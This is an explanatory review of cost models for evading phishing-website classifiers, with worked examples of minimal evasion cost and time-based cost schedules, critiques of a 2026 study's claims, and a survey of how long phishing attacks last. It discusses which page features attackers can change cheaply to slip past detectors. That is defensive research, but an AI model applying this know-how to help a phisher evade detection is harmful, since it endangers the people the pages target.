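# Estimating what it costs an attacker to change a classifier's inputs from the time each change takes

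## Classifier evasion and the cost of changing a feature

Much security software uses a classifier to decide whether something is malicious. A classifier is a program that takes a list of measurements describing a website, email, account or file and outputs a label, such as "phishing" or "legitimate". Each measurement is called a feature, such as the age of a website's domain (its registered name) or the number of replies an account has posted. Developers usually build a classifier by training it on past examples whose labels they already know.

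Attackers can change what a classifier measures to avoid detection, which security researchers call evasion. For example, a phisher, who runs a fake login page to collect passwords, may alter the page and put it back up after browsers block it. Almost any classifier fails if the attacker can change everything, so it is more useful to ask how difficult an evasion is. Some changes take an hour and others take months, and since at least 2004 researchers have assigned each change a cost, a number that represents its difficulty. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, do this for phishing websites and base each cost on how long the change takes to have its effect.

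### A phishing website worked by hand

A classifier might use three features to judge a fake bank login page. Each feature is −1 if it looks suspicious, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it looks legitimate, as in the data that Allagan and colleagues use.

- Links: do the links on the page lead to the site's own domain? Most of them lead to the real bank, so the value is −1.
- Certificate: does the site have a trustworthy encryption certificate, the thing behind the padlock in a browser? It has a doubtful one, so the value is 0.
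- Domain age: how long ago did someone register the domain? Last week, so the value is −1.

Real classifiers combine dozens of features in complicated ways. This invented one calculates a score as links + 2 × certificate + 3 × domain age and accepts the site if the score is 0 or more. The fake bank scores −1 + 0 − 3 = −4, so the classifier rejects it.

An edit is a change by the attacker that moves one feature from one value to another, such as certificate from 0 to +1. The manipulation cost is the number a model assigns to that edit, and the full table of such numbers, one for each permitted edit, is the cost schedule. For the fake bank, borrow the phishing study's figures: one step up costs 1 for links or certificate and 4 for domain age, and a two-step edit costs twice as much. The attacker's budget is the largest total they can pay. The minimal evasion cost, or MEC, is the smallest total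 that gets a caught site accepted. In symbols, with c(j, v → v′) for the cost of moving feature j from v to v′:

C(x → x′) = the sum of c(j, v → v′) over all edits that turn x into x′

MEC(x) = the smallest C(x → x′) for which the classifier accepts x′

To find it by hand, work upwards from the cheapest combinations.

| Edits | Total cost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4 | Caught |
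| Links to 0 | 1 | −3 | Caught |
| Certificate to +1 | 1 | −2 | Caught |
| Links to +1 | 2 | −2 | Caught |
| Links to 0, certificate to +1 | 2 | −1 | Caught |
| Links to +1, certificate to +1 | 3 | 0 | Accepted |
| Links to 0, domain age to 0 | 5 | 0 | Accepted |
| Domain age to +1 | 8 | +2 | Accepted |

No set of edits costing 2 or less evades the classifier, so the MEC is 3, the smallest budget with which an attacker can succeed. Domain age has the most influence on the score, and changing it alone would be enough, but this attacker leaves it unchanged because two other edits achieve evasion at less than half the cost.

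Allagan and colleagues automate the same procedure, which is called uniform-cost search. The program keeps a list of altered versions of the site. At each step it examines the version with the lowest total cost and adds every version one more edit away to the list. Because no edit has a negative cost, the first accepted version it examines must have the lowest cost of all accepted versions. With 30 features, the search takes a median of 0.3 seconds per website.

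### Why distances made for images fit badly

Much research on fooling classifiers measures an attack by the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, a practice that comes from image recognition. The distance is usually an Lp norm of the difference between the two inputs, treated as lists of numbers. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, L∞ takes the largest single change, and L0 counts how many entries differ. An attack counts as successful if the classifier gets x′ wrong while ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is a small allowance.

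Measuring a change by distance makes sense for pictures. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out that every pixel is the same kind of quantity on the same fixed scale, and that a picture with small changes looks much the same to a person. Data in tables mixes numbers with categories. Moving a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one entry, the smallest possible L0 distance, but makes it a different application. An attacker cannot change some other entries, such as a date of birth, or can change them only at prohibitive cost.

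An attacker on a fraud detector also has no clear reason to keep a changed input similar to the original. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) ask whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", and find no sensible answer. But the switch costs the fraudster something, and they argue that a threat model should limit this cost.

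The cost of changing an input can differ between features and between directions of change in the same feature. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) has an example of each. A spammer pays less for new domain names than for new hosting servers, and removing a signature from a piece of malware is easier than adding one signed by Microsoft. Domain age also differs by direction, because an attacker can register a new domain today but has to wait for an older one. Every Lp norm assigns the same length to an increase in a feature and an equal decrease.

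For the fake bank, changing the links and certificate covers an L1 distance of 3, while raising domain age from −1 to +1 covers a distance of 2. Every accepted version at distance 2 involves a change to domain age. A defender relying on L1 distance would therefore conclude that the danger lies in domain age, the one feature this attacker would leave alone.

Distance can also make evasion look too easy. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) tested a detector of Twitter bots. For each account, they compared the lowest cost of evasion through changes a real account could undergo with the L1 distance to evasion if features could take any value. The cost was up to 26 times the distance, and up to 486 times when the attacker wanted the detector to be at least 75% confident that the bot was human.

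Researchers still use Lp budgets partly because they are convenient. Choosing a single ε requires no knowledge of how attackers work, and a separate limit on each feature lets an algorithm split one big problem into many small ones. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) applies equal L∞ budgets to network-traffic features. At a budget of 0.50, its attack got past XGBoost, a popular tree-based classifier, 64.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random noise with the same budget. According to the paper, these rates measure the model's susceptibility, but real network traffic may not be able to take the altered forms.

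### Two decades of attack-cost models

The idea of assigning costs to edits is older than the image research. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) defined a cost for changing each feature from any one value to any other, added the costs up, and searched for the "minimum cost camouflage" of a spam email. This is already a full cost schedule, in which a change and its reverse can have different costs. The cost can be infinite for a change the attacker cannot make, and the attacker gives up when the minimum cost camouflage costs more than a successful evasion is worth. The framework assumes that both sides know each other's costs. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely to hold in practice, but they expect each side to be able to make a rough guess.

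A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who does not know the classifier and can only send it test inputs. They simplified the costs to a linear function:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the version the attacker would ideally send, and Lowd and Meek describe aᵢ on a conference poster as the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For a spammer, xᵃ is the email with the best sales pitch, and deleting the product's name should cost more than deleting most other words. The absolute value signs make raising and lowering a feature cost the same, so this simplification cannot give the two directions different costs, as Dalvi and colleagues could.

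If the classifier adds up weighted features and those features can take any value, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. In the fake bank example, that feature is the certificate, which has a weight of 2 and a cost of 1 per step. But the certificate cannot go above +1, so the attacker must then change the links, which have the next-highest ratio.

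Related work uses game theory to study people who are not criminals but still change their features to suit a classifier. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagine a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in the household, because that number correlates with success. Books are cheap, so parents buy enough to fill an attic. In the model, both the school and the parents know what a change costs, and parents make it only if admission is worth more to them than that cost.

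Kireev and colleagues write that security researchers largely abandoned cost-based models in favor of Lp and similar distances after discovering how easily small changes fool image classifiers.

Kulynych and colleagues reintroduced cost in a more flexible form. They draw a graph in which each point is a version of the input that the attacker could produce, and each arrow is one change with a cost. An evasion is a path through the graph, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its arrows. The phishing study's search runs on a graph of this kind. The graph determines which combinations are possible, but someone still has to assign the costs. In the main experiment every change cost the same, so making an account older cost no more than adding some likes. The bots needed 2.2 changes on average.

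Later models set costs more carefully. Chen and colleagues assign increases and decreases in each feature separately to cost categories, from negligible to high. Kireev and colleagues measure costs in dollars and compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker earns from it.

### Labour time, waiting time and money

A single manipulation cost can represent quite different resources that an attacker might run short of, such as labour time and waiting time. Labour time is the hours of work that a person or program must put into an edit. Rewriting the links on the fake bank's page takes labour time because someone has to edit a file and upload it, and the feature changes the next time the classifier reads the page. Waiting time is the calendar time that must pass before an edit takes effect, however much work the attacker does. Increasing a domain's age takes almost entirely waiting time,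 since registration takes minutes and a bigger team or better script can't make the domain age faster.

In a second experiment, Kulynych and colleagues measured cost in money, using the prices that online services charged. A ghost-written tweet or reply cost about 2 dollars, and a like or a retweet about 2.5 cents. At those prices, the attacker could get 70% of the detected bots past the classifier, for an average of 35.70 dollars each. Using real prices meant restricting the attacker to features that such services sell, which excluded account age.

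Models often convert one kind of cost into another with little explanation. Kireev and colleagues set a fraudster's cost at 10 cents for changing the device type and 20 cents for changing the email domain, reasoning that registering a new address takes more time and effort. They used their judgement to convert labour time into dollars. Allagan and colleagues measure cost in units of "operational friction", which they tie to elapsed time and keep separate from money.

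Rough numbers may be good enough for a schedule. Hardt and colleagues concede that a cost function "can never be perfectly realistic", but in their experiments on review spam, a classifier built on a deliberately inexact cost function still beat a standard classifier. Kireev and colleagues add that a defender needs only a lower bound on costs, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with certain costs also withstands anyone whose costs are higher. The defender still has to find that lower bound, though, and the attacker's budget matters too. In their experiments, an attacker with a budget of 1,000 made a high profit against a defender who had prepared for a budget of 10. Kireev and colleagues list the need to estimate costs, budgets and gains correctly as the main limitation of their work.

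The fake bank example shows both behaviors. Doubling every cost doubles the MEC to 6, but the attacker still edits the links and the certificate. Making the cost of changing domain age ten times as high affects neither the MEC nor the attacker's edits. Reducing that cost to 1 per step lowers the MEC to 2, and every lowest-cost evasion then involves changing domain age.

Allagan and colleagues hold that their structural conclusions need only the cost ordering, which ranks edits from lowest to highest cost. In the small example, the ranking is not quite enough. If domain age costs 2.2 to raise by one step and 2.5 to raise by two, it still costs more than any edit to links or certificate, so the ranking is unchanged. But the attacker now changes only domain age, at a cost of 2.5, because the two lower-cost edits together cost 3.

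## The time-based cost schedule for phishing websites

Allagan and colleagues set the cost of an edit by how long it takes to show up in the feature, a rule they call the time-to-effect principle. They assign one unit to an edit the attacker can complete within a day, and four units to one that takes several weeks to build up elsewhere on the internet, such as more visitors or a better reputation. Most phishing campaigns end within three days, according to the evidence they cite, so an edit that takes weeks usually comes too late to help.

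### The base and strict schedules

The schedule has three groups of features. Surface features describe the page and its presentation. Semi-domain features include the length of the domain's registration. Infrastructure features reflect a site's history and standing, which build up slowly.

| Group | Examples | One step up (−1 to 0, or 0 to +1) | −1 straight to +1 | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
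| Surface | Where links lead, where the form sends its data, hyphens in the domain name, certificate | 1 | 2 | Hours to days |
| Semi-domain | Length of registration, listing in Google | 3 | 6 | Days to weeks |
| Infrastructure | Traffic, DNS record, domain age, PageRank | 4 | 8 | Weeks to months |

The DNS record connects a domain name to a server, and PageRank is Google's old score for a site based on the links to it from other pages.

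The principle defines only the costs of 1 and 4, and Allagan and colleagues give no separate rule for the cost of 3. The costs are also not proportional to the times, since several weeks is at least 14 times as long as a day but is assigned only four times the cost.

The table shows the base schedule. A second version, the strict schedule, assigns an infinite cost to raising any infrastructure feature to +1, whether from −1 or 0. It represents a campaign too short to make a new domain look fully established. Moving an infrastructure feature from −1 to 0 still costs 4, and the costs of all surface and semi-domain edits are unchanged.

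### The data, the models and the attacker

The experiment uses *Phishing Websites* (Mohammad and McCluskey, 2015), a dataset of 11,055 websites with 30 features each. The websites came mainly from two archives of reported phishing and from Google searches; 4,898 are phishing sites and 6,157 are legitimate. The files contain the coded features but not the web pages.

Most features can't take the neutral value, 0. In *PhishingWebsites*, a listing of the same data on the dataset-sharing site OpenML (Mohammad, McCluskey and Thabtah, 2016), 22 of the 30 features take only two values. Among the infrastructure examples in the table, only traffic takes three. A real website in this data can't have a domain age of 0, for instance. But the search algorithm that Allagan and colleagues print lets the attacker set any feature to 0, so some of the edits it evaluates produce combinations that no website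 in the data could have.

They trained four common kinds of classifier on three quarters of the websites:

- Logistic regression adds up weighted features, much like the fake bank's score.
- A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.
- Gradient-boosted decision trees, or GBDT, build trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
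- XGBoost is another version of the same idea.

None of the four was trained to resist evasion. The remaining quarter, 2,764 sites of which 1,225 were phishing, was the test set.

An attacker has a reason to edit a site only if the classifier catches it. To compare the models on equal terms, Allagan and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the phishing sites that all four models caught. They also repeated the calculation on all the sites each model caught, and the medians were the same.

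The modelled attacker can only move features towards +1, which represents a phisher who only cleans up suspicious signs. Allagan and colleagues argue that this restriction makes their results conservative, because an attacker with more options can never face a higher minimum cost. That is correct, but the model leaves out some changes that could help the attacker. With trees, moving a feature towards −1 can occasionally make a site look more legitimate.

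But the model also assumes, in the attacker's favor, that a phisher can make each edit separately, without disturbing other features or spoiling the fake page. If some edits are impossible in practice, the true MEC is higher. There is some evidence that feature edits can carry over to real pages. *CaFA* (2025) describes a cost-aware attack on classifiers of tabular data, with a case study of 11 reported phishing pages. In the example it sets out in full, the researchers calculated which features to change and then altered the page accordingly. They hid one addition in JavaScript that never runs, so that it would not affect other features or be visible to users.

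### Running the search

A classifier with three features can illustrate the uniform-cost search step by step. Certificate is a surface feature, and domain age and traffic are infrastructure features. The classifier accepts a site if at least two of the three are +1, like a majority vote of three one-question trees.

Site A has a bad certificate and a new domain but many visitors, so its values are −1, −1 and +1. The search under the base schedule runs as follows.

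| Step | Version examined (certificate, age, traffic) | Total cost | Result | Versions added to the list, with total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1, +1 | 0 | Caught | Certificate 0 (1), certificate +1 (2), age 0 (4), age +1 (8) |
| 2 | 0, −1, +1 | 1 | Caught | Certificate +1 (2), age 0 (5), age +1 (9) |
| 3 | +1, −1, +1 | 2 | Accepted | None, the search stops |

The MEC is 2. The classifier would also accept the version with domain age at +1, which joined the list in step 1, but the program tests each version only when its turn comes. The winning version joined the list twice, once as a single edit costing 2 and once as two edits costing 1 each. Both routes have the same total cost, but their different numbers of edits matter for any statistic that counts edits.

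Site B already has a good certificate (+1), but its domain is new (−1) and it has few visitors (−1), so the attacker has no low-cost edit left. Under the base schedule, the lowest-cost evasion raises either domain age or traffic to +1 and has a cost of 8. The strict schedule forbids both changes. The program tries setting domain age to 0, traffic to 0, and then both to 0, but the classifier still labels the site as phishing each time. No candidates remain, so the MEC is infinite.

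A classifier could instead add up the three features and accept a total of 1 or more. It always agrees with the vote when every feature is −1 or +1, but can disagree when some are 0. With domain age and traffic both at 0, site B has a total of 1, so the adding classifier accepts it, at a cost of 8, even under the strict schedule.

With 30 features of three values each, there are about 206 trillion possible versions of a site, but the search is still quick when evasion has a low cost. Even if all 30 features were surface features starting at −1, only 496 versions would cost 2 or less: the original, 30 with one feature at 0, 30 with one feature at +1, and 435 with two features at 0. When evasion has a high cost, a more selective method helps. On their Twitter bots, Kulynych and colleagues also tried A*, which adds an estimate of the remaining cost when choosing which version to examine next.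 It found the same minimum costs while examining up to 32 times fewer versions.

Allagan and colleagues stop the search at a budget of 18 units. When they report that a site cannot evade, they mean that no set of edits costing 18 units or less makes the classifier accept it.

### Results with all 30 features

| Model | Accuracy | Phishing sites caught | Median MEC | Middle half of MECs | Edits on the top three features |
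|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.927 | 90.0% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 0.950 | 91.3% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% |
| GBDT | 0.953 | 93.2% | 2 | 2 to 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 0.965 | 95.3% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% |

All four models did well on the ordinary test, and each had a median MEC of 2 under the base schedule. Two units is only enough to move one surface feature from suspicious to legitimate, or two surface features up by one step each, which is a day or two of work according to the schedule. The strict schedule made almost no difference here because it treats surface edits the same way as the base schedule.

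The identical medians make the models look more alike than they are. Costs in this schedule are whole numbers and most sites have an MEC between 1 and 3, so four fairly different models can easily share a median. The survival rate gives more detail. It is the share of caught sites that an attacker with budget B cannot get past the classifier:

S(B) = Pr(MEC > B)

In the models for which Allagan and colleagues report survival rates, 22% to 28% of sites survive a budget of 2, and only 2% to 3% survive a budget of 4. When they resampled the 300 sites to estimate the uncertainty, XGBoost's median ranged from 2 to 3. XGBoost is therefore somewhat harder to evade than its median suggests, but it is still far from safe.

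The attacker needs unlimited tests against the classifier to find the exact minimum. Allagan and colleagues also simulated attackers who could make only 50, 100 or 500 tests and took the most promising edit each time. With 50 tests, survival at a budget of 2 was at most 8 percentage points higher than under the exact search, so the low costs do not depend much on unlimited testing.

They also calculate a feature robustness index, the average of S(B) over budgets from 0 to 18, but their figures for it can't be right. Every caught site survives any budget below 1, so the index must be at least 1/18, or about 0.056, yet they report values between 0.042 and 0.049 for a set of seven surface features.

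#### Why so few features account for the edits

The robustness concentration index measures how far evasion depends on a few features. It takes the lowest-cost evasion of each site, counts the edits to each feature, and calculates the share that falls on the k most-edited features:

RCIₖ = edits to the k most-edited features / all edits

With k = 3, the index was between 0.82 and 0.96 under the base schedule, compared with 0.10 if edits were spread evenly over 30 features. For GBDT, the three features were where the page's links lead, the certificate, and where the form sends what the victim types. Ties like the one in the site A example can change the count, so Allagan and colleagues repeated the calculation, breaking ties at random in ten different ways, and found that the index hardly changed.

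The concentration is partly due to low costs and partly due to these features' strong influence on the classifier, which may be specific to this data. According to the OpenML listing by Mohammad and colleagues, a decision tree that splits the data once, on a single feature, mislabels only 11% of the websites. If one feature is enough to classify most websites correctly, changing it can make most of those classifications wrong.

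The way the data are coded may also contribute to the concentration. Links, certificate and form destination are all among the eight features with three values. On a real site, an attacker can raise a three-valued surface feature by one step for 1 unit, while the smallest change to a two-valued surface feature is the full jump, which costs 2. If two surface features are equally quick to change and equally influential, the search will therefore often favor the one with a neutral value. Allagan and colleagues do not test how much of the concentration this explains.

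Newer data might give different results. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is old and lacks signals that modern detectors use, such as a page's visual similarity to the real one. The accuracy figures may also be too high. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, find that existing phishing datasets make detectors look better than they are. They attribute this to leakage, where information about the test cases gets into the training data, and to an unrealistic proportion of phishing sites. In the dataset Allagan and colleagues use, 44% of the sites are phishing, a far higher share than people encounter when browsing.

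An earlier experiment on the same data found evasion easy without using time-based costs. Shirazi, Bezawada and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sampling Attacks Against Phishing Detection*, set aside 200 phishing sites from each of four datasets, including this one, and changed up to four features at a time. They measured cost by the number of features changed and the straight-line distance between the old and new values, so a month-long change counted the same as an hour-long one. With four features changed, almost all the sites got past the classifier. These detectors are therefore fragile even when time is ignored, and the time-based schedule adds the finding that quick edits are enough to evade them.

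### Eight features and the sites that could not evade

If surface features are the weak point, a defender might try removing them. Allagan and colleagues tested this with RA-8, a set of eight features that are mostly about infrastructure but still include the certificate. Under the base schedule, keeping that one easily changed feature cancelled most of the benefit of removing the others. The median MEC was still 2 for every model, and at least 97% of evasions began with a change to the certificate.

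Under the strict schedule, 18% of sites could no longer evade the random forest, 17% could no longer evade GBDT, and 19% could no longer evade XGBoost. For logistic regression, the figure was still 0%. Among the sites that could evade, the median MEC remained 2.

Like site B, the sites that could not evade the classifier started with the certificate already at +1. The classifier had flagged them because of other features, and the strict schedule blocked the necessary edits to those features. When Allagan and colleagues divided the sites by the certificate's starting value, those starting at −1 or 0 evaded at a median cost of between 1 and 2.

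Every site could evade logistic regression, which Allagan and colleagues attribute to other low-cost paths in the linear model, without identifying them. Zeros are a likely candidate. The strict schedule still allows an infrastructure feature to move from −1 to 0, and in a model that adds up features, that moves the score part of the way toward legitimate, as in the second version of the site B example. A tree trained on only −1 and +1 for a feature has to treat 0 as one or the other. If it treats 0 as −1, the 4-unit change has no effect on its output. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to check. Shirazi and colleagues allowed a feature to take only values that real phishing sites in the data had. Under the same rule, some sites might also be unable to evade logistic regression.

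The 17 to 19% also depends entirely on the infinite costs, since all of these sites evade within 18 units under the base schedule. The result estimates what a defender would gain if attackers could not finish upgrading their infrastructure in time, which the experiment assumes but does not test.

The smaller feature set also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points, to between 86.9% and 90.4%. Kireev and colleagues went further on three other datasets, blanking out every feature their attacker could change. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 77.3% for Twitter bots, from 75.5% to 68.5% for payment fraud, and from 68.0% to 55.6% for home loans, where guessing would score about 50%. The size of the loss depends on how much of the useful information the removed features carry.

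### The cost-floor proposition

Allagan and colleagues support their experiment with a short mathematical result. Let c_min be the lowest cost of any permitted edit, which is 1 in their schedules. Take a classifier f and the phishing sites it catches.

**Proposition.** If a share α of the caught sites can evade f through a single edit costing c_min, then

Pr(MEC ≤ c_min) ≥ α

If α is at least ½, the median MEC is at most c_min.

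**Proof.** Consider a site that can evade through a single edit costing c_min. That edit is one of the possible evasions, and the MEC is the lowest cost among all of them, so the site's MEC is at most c_min. Such sites make up a share α of the caught sites, which gives the inequality. If α is at least ½, then at least half of the caught sites have an MEC of c_min or less, so the median can't be higher than c_min. ∎

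The proof is sound, and Allagan and colleagues call it elementary. The inequality is an equality if α counts every site that can evade this way. Evasion takes at least one edit, and two edits cost at least twice c_min, so a caught site can have an MEC of c_min only if one lowest-cost edit is enough. Measuring α is then the same as measuring the share of sites with an MEC of 1, so the measurement cannot confirm the proposition.

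For the median, everything depends on whether α reaches one half. These are the measured shares.

| Feature set | Schedule | Share evading with one edit of cost 1 | Observed median MEC | Does the proposition limit the median to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 features | Base | 0.31 | 2 | No |
| All 30 features | Strict | 0.33 | 2 | No |
| RA-8 | Base | 0.28 | 2 | No |
| RA-8 | Strict | 0.15 | 2 | No |
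| Seven surface features | Base | 0.62 | 1 | Yes |

The share of sites guaranteed an MEC of 1 exceeds one half only for the surface-only set. With all 30 features, the proposition guarantees an MEC of 1 for 31% of sites and sets no limit for the other 69%, which could have had an MEC of 10. Allagan and colleagues write at one point that the proposition prevents the median from exceeding c_min in any of their feature sets, but the median exceeds c_min in four of the five rows above. Elsewhere they correctly explain that fewer than half the sites evade at cost 1, so the median falls at the next level up. The median of 2 is an observed result, and the proposition would also have allowed 5 or 8.

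Even 0.31 is probably too high for three of the four models: the random forest, GBDT and XGBoost. Their lower-quartile MEC is 2, so no more than about a quarter of sites can have an MEC of 1. The 0.31 fits logistic regression. Allagan and colleagues do not name the classifier behind each row. If the rows come from different models, that would also explain the drop from 0.28 to 0.15 in RA-8. The schedules cannot explain it, because the edits with a cost of 1 are the same in both.

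### Whether a better classifier could raise the cost

Allagan and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the proposition, that choosing a different kind of classifier will not help. They write in their abstract that no classifier can raise the affected part of the MEC distribution above c_min unless the features or the costs change. A corollary extends the proposition to several classifiers at once, but only if a share α of the sites can evade each of them through a single lowest-cost edit. Each classifier has its own α. The corollary assumes that the classifiers all share this weakness, so it can't explain why they would.

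A defender can raise the MEC without changing the features or their costs by requiring a higher score. The fake bank's score started at −4, and the classifier accepted a score of 0 or more, for an MEC of 3. If the classifier instead requires a score of at least 2, fixing the links and the certificate is no longer enough. The lowest-cost evasion then moves the links to 0, the certificate to +1 and the domain age to 0, and costs 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, twice the original MEC. But the classifier also rejects every legitimate site that scores 0 or 1. Allagan and colleagues kept the acceptance threshold at 0.5 for all models, so their results do not show how much a defender could raise the MEC by accepting more false alarms.

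Training can also raise the cost of evasion. Chen and colleagues took attack costs into account when building trees to detect malicious links on Twitter. For each possible split, their algorithm works out which training examples could be moved to the other side within the attacker's cost limit, and assumes the attacker makes the most damaging moves. The best of their 19 models cost 10.6 times as much to evade as one with ordinary training. However, most of their features can take more than three values, so training has a wider choice of thresholds than it would with the phishing data. They also found that preparing for larger changes generally reduced accuracy and did not always make the model harder to evade.

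So the experiment supports the narrower claim that four popular kinds of classifier, with ordinary training and an ordinary threshold, take about equally little time to evade on this dataset. The advice to remove or harden features that are quick to change may still be right in many cases. When Kireev and colleagues trained fraud detectors to withstand attackers with large budgets, accuracy fell so far that blanking out the changeable features was the better choice.

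## How long a phishing attack lasts

A cost schedule based on time needs a deadline. The attack window is the period in which an attack can still succeed, before someone detects it or takes it down. An attacker who starts an edit on the day of launch benefits from the edit only if it takes effect within that window.

Allagan and colleagues base their three-day window on *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). They write that campaigns in that study had a median duration under 21 hours and that 95% ended within 72 hours. But *Sunrise to Sunset* reports 21 hours as the average, not the median, and its text has no 72-hour figure. Other measurements of an attack's duration range from about an hour to several months, depending on which events mark its start and end.

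### Four ways to time one attack

Suppose the fake bank's page goes online at 08:00 on a Monday and the first victim arrives at 10:00. At 19:00 the page appears on a blocklist, a list of known phishing addresses that browsers use to warn people. The last victim at this address visits at 07:00 on Tuesday, and the hosting company removes the page at noon. The phisher then puts a copy at a new address on the same domain, and keeps moving it until the last victim of the whole attack visits, two weeks after the first.

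| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Fake bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim span | First victim visits the page | Last victim visits the page | 21 hours |
| Uptime | Page goes online | Page goes offline | 28 hours |
| Time after detection | Page appears on a blocklist | Page goes offline | 17 hours |
| Domain campaign | First victim visits any page on the domain | Last victim visits any page on the domain | 14 days |

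Victim span fits the definition of the attack window most closely, because a page without visitors earns the attacker nothing. It is also the hardest to measure, because researchers can easily check whether a page is online but rarely see who visits it.

The right measure also depends on the feature. The links and the form belong to a page, while domain age and traffic belong to the domain and can keep increasing as the phisher moves the page around within it. The domain campaign, the longest of the four measures, is therefore usually the better deadline for infrastructure edits.

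### From the first victim to the last

Oest and colleagues could see victims because many phishing pages load images or scripts from the company they imitate, or send people to its real site afterwards. Both leave a record in the company's logs. The researchers worked with a major financial company and compared a year of its logs, up to September 2019, with lists of known phishing addresses. The comparison yielded 404,628 distinct phishing addresses and 4.8 million records of visits by known customers.

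On average, the first victim arrived 8 hours and 44 minutes before a list included the site, and the last arrived 12 hours and 26 minutes after. The average time between the first and last victims was therefore 21 hours and 10 minutes.

The attacker gains far more from the early hours of this window than from the late ones. Just over 62% of victims visited before detection. Browser warnings then began to work, and two hours after detection the attacks were less than half as effective as before. An edit that takes effect near the end of the window therefore gains the attacker little, even though it meets the deadline. Criminals made fraudulent transactions an average of 5.19 days after a victim's visit, but they no longer needed the page for that.

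When Oest and colleagues grouped the addresses by domain, the average time from first to last victim rose from 21 hours to 13.55 days. The campaign with the most visits ran for 259 days on a hijacked website. By the time blocklists had added its addresses, the attackers had moved to others on the same domain. Grouping by domain can overstate a campaign's length by merging unrelated attackers who broke into the same website, or understate it by splitting one group of attackers who switch between domains.

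### How long phishing pages stay online

Bijmans, Booij and colleagues (2021), in *Catching Phishers By Their Bait*, measured how long phishing sites aimed at customers of Dutch banks stayed online. They watched the public logs of new encryption certificates for suspicious domain names, then visited each site every hour for up to seven days. To confirm that a site was phishing, they looked for files and phrases from 70 phishing kits (ready-made packages of fake pages). Between September 2020 and January 2021 they found 1,363 phishing domains, with a median uptime of 24 hours.

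The average uptime was 45 hours, but this leaves out 75 domains that stayed up for more than a week. These domains had obtained new certificates, which restarted the monitoring. Including them at just seven days each would raise the average above 50 hours.

Bijmans and colleagues also found that only 7.6% of their domains loaded files directly from the organization they imitated. Oest and colleagues' method would have missed many of the others, except where a page sent victims on to the real site. The two studies may therefore describe different kinds of phishing, even though their figures of 21 and 24 hours are similar.

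*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, but it measures from a later point, when a phishing address was listed by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that shares reports of phishing. It took 286,237 addresses from the APWG. Over five months, a program checked every 30 minutes whether each site was still up, stopping after three failures in a row. The median time from listing to disappearance was 5.46 hours and the average was 54 hours. The median was 1.76 hours for sites imitating the US Postal Service and 8.68 hours for those imitating Facebook.

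Lee and colleagues regard the time before listing as negligible, but the other two studies suggest that it may often be longer than the time after listing, which has a median of 5.46 hours. Oest and colleagues measured almost nine hours between the first victim and detection. Bijmans and colleagues compared their own discoveries with APWG's list and found 77 domains on both. They had detected 76 of these before APWG, with a median lead of 11.3 hours.

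The 54-hour average is also hard to reconcile with the number of visits. Lee and colleagues count 2.74 million visits, or 9.6 per address. At the planned rate of one visit every half hour, 9.6 visits cover less than five hours, and a site that stays up for 54 hours should receive about 108. Either the program visited many sites less often than planned, or the average is too high. The median is consistent with the number of visits.

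Lee and colleagues found that sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median lifespan of 17 days, while those that changed it once lasted 1.93 hours. They conclude that changing a page's appearance helps it survive, which may be true, but a site also has to survive long enough to change that often. If the program takes a screenshot every half hour, it needs at least 50 hours to record 100 changes, so no site that disappeared within two days could enter that group. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if the changes had no effect on survival.

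The shortest times are for domains that criminals register themselves. In a 2025 study, researchers reported 768 phishing domains to registrars, the companies that sell domain names. The reported domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for an unreported comparison group, and no domain in either group lasted 18 hours. *INFERMAL* (2025), which describes the study, suggests that registrars may already have been getting warnings from other sources.

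Two 2026 papers repeat older estimates. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* describes an experiment by Han and colleagues, who let attackers install 643 phishing kits on decoy servers and found that the kits were active for less than ten days. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, a review, cites a different 2020 paper by Oest when it states that phishing domains often survive less than 24 hours before being blocked. These estimates are compatible because a kit can keep running on a server after browsers start to block its address.

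### Checking the 21-hour and 72-hour figures

The 21 hours that Allagan and colleagues cite is the difference between the average arrival times of the first and last victims. The median could well be lower, because a few long attacks can pull an average up, but Oest and colleagues do not report it. They do graph the share of victim visits that had happened by each hour. Even if that graph reached 95% at 72 hours, it would show that 95% of visits had happened by then, not that 95% of campaigns had ended.

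The 72-hour figure doesn't follow from the average either. If D is the length of an attack and its average is 21.2 hours, then

Pr(D ≥ 72 hours) ≤ 21.2 / 72 ≈ 0.29

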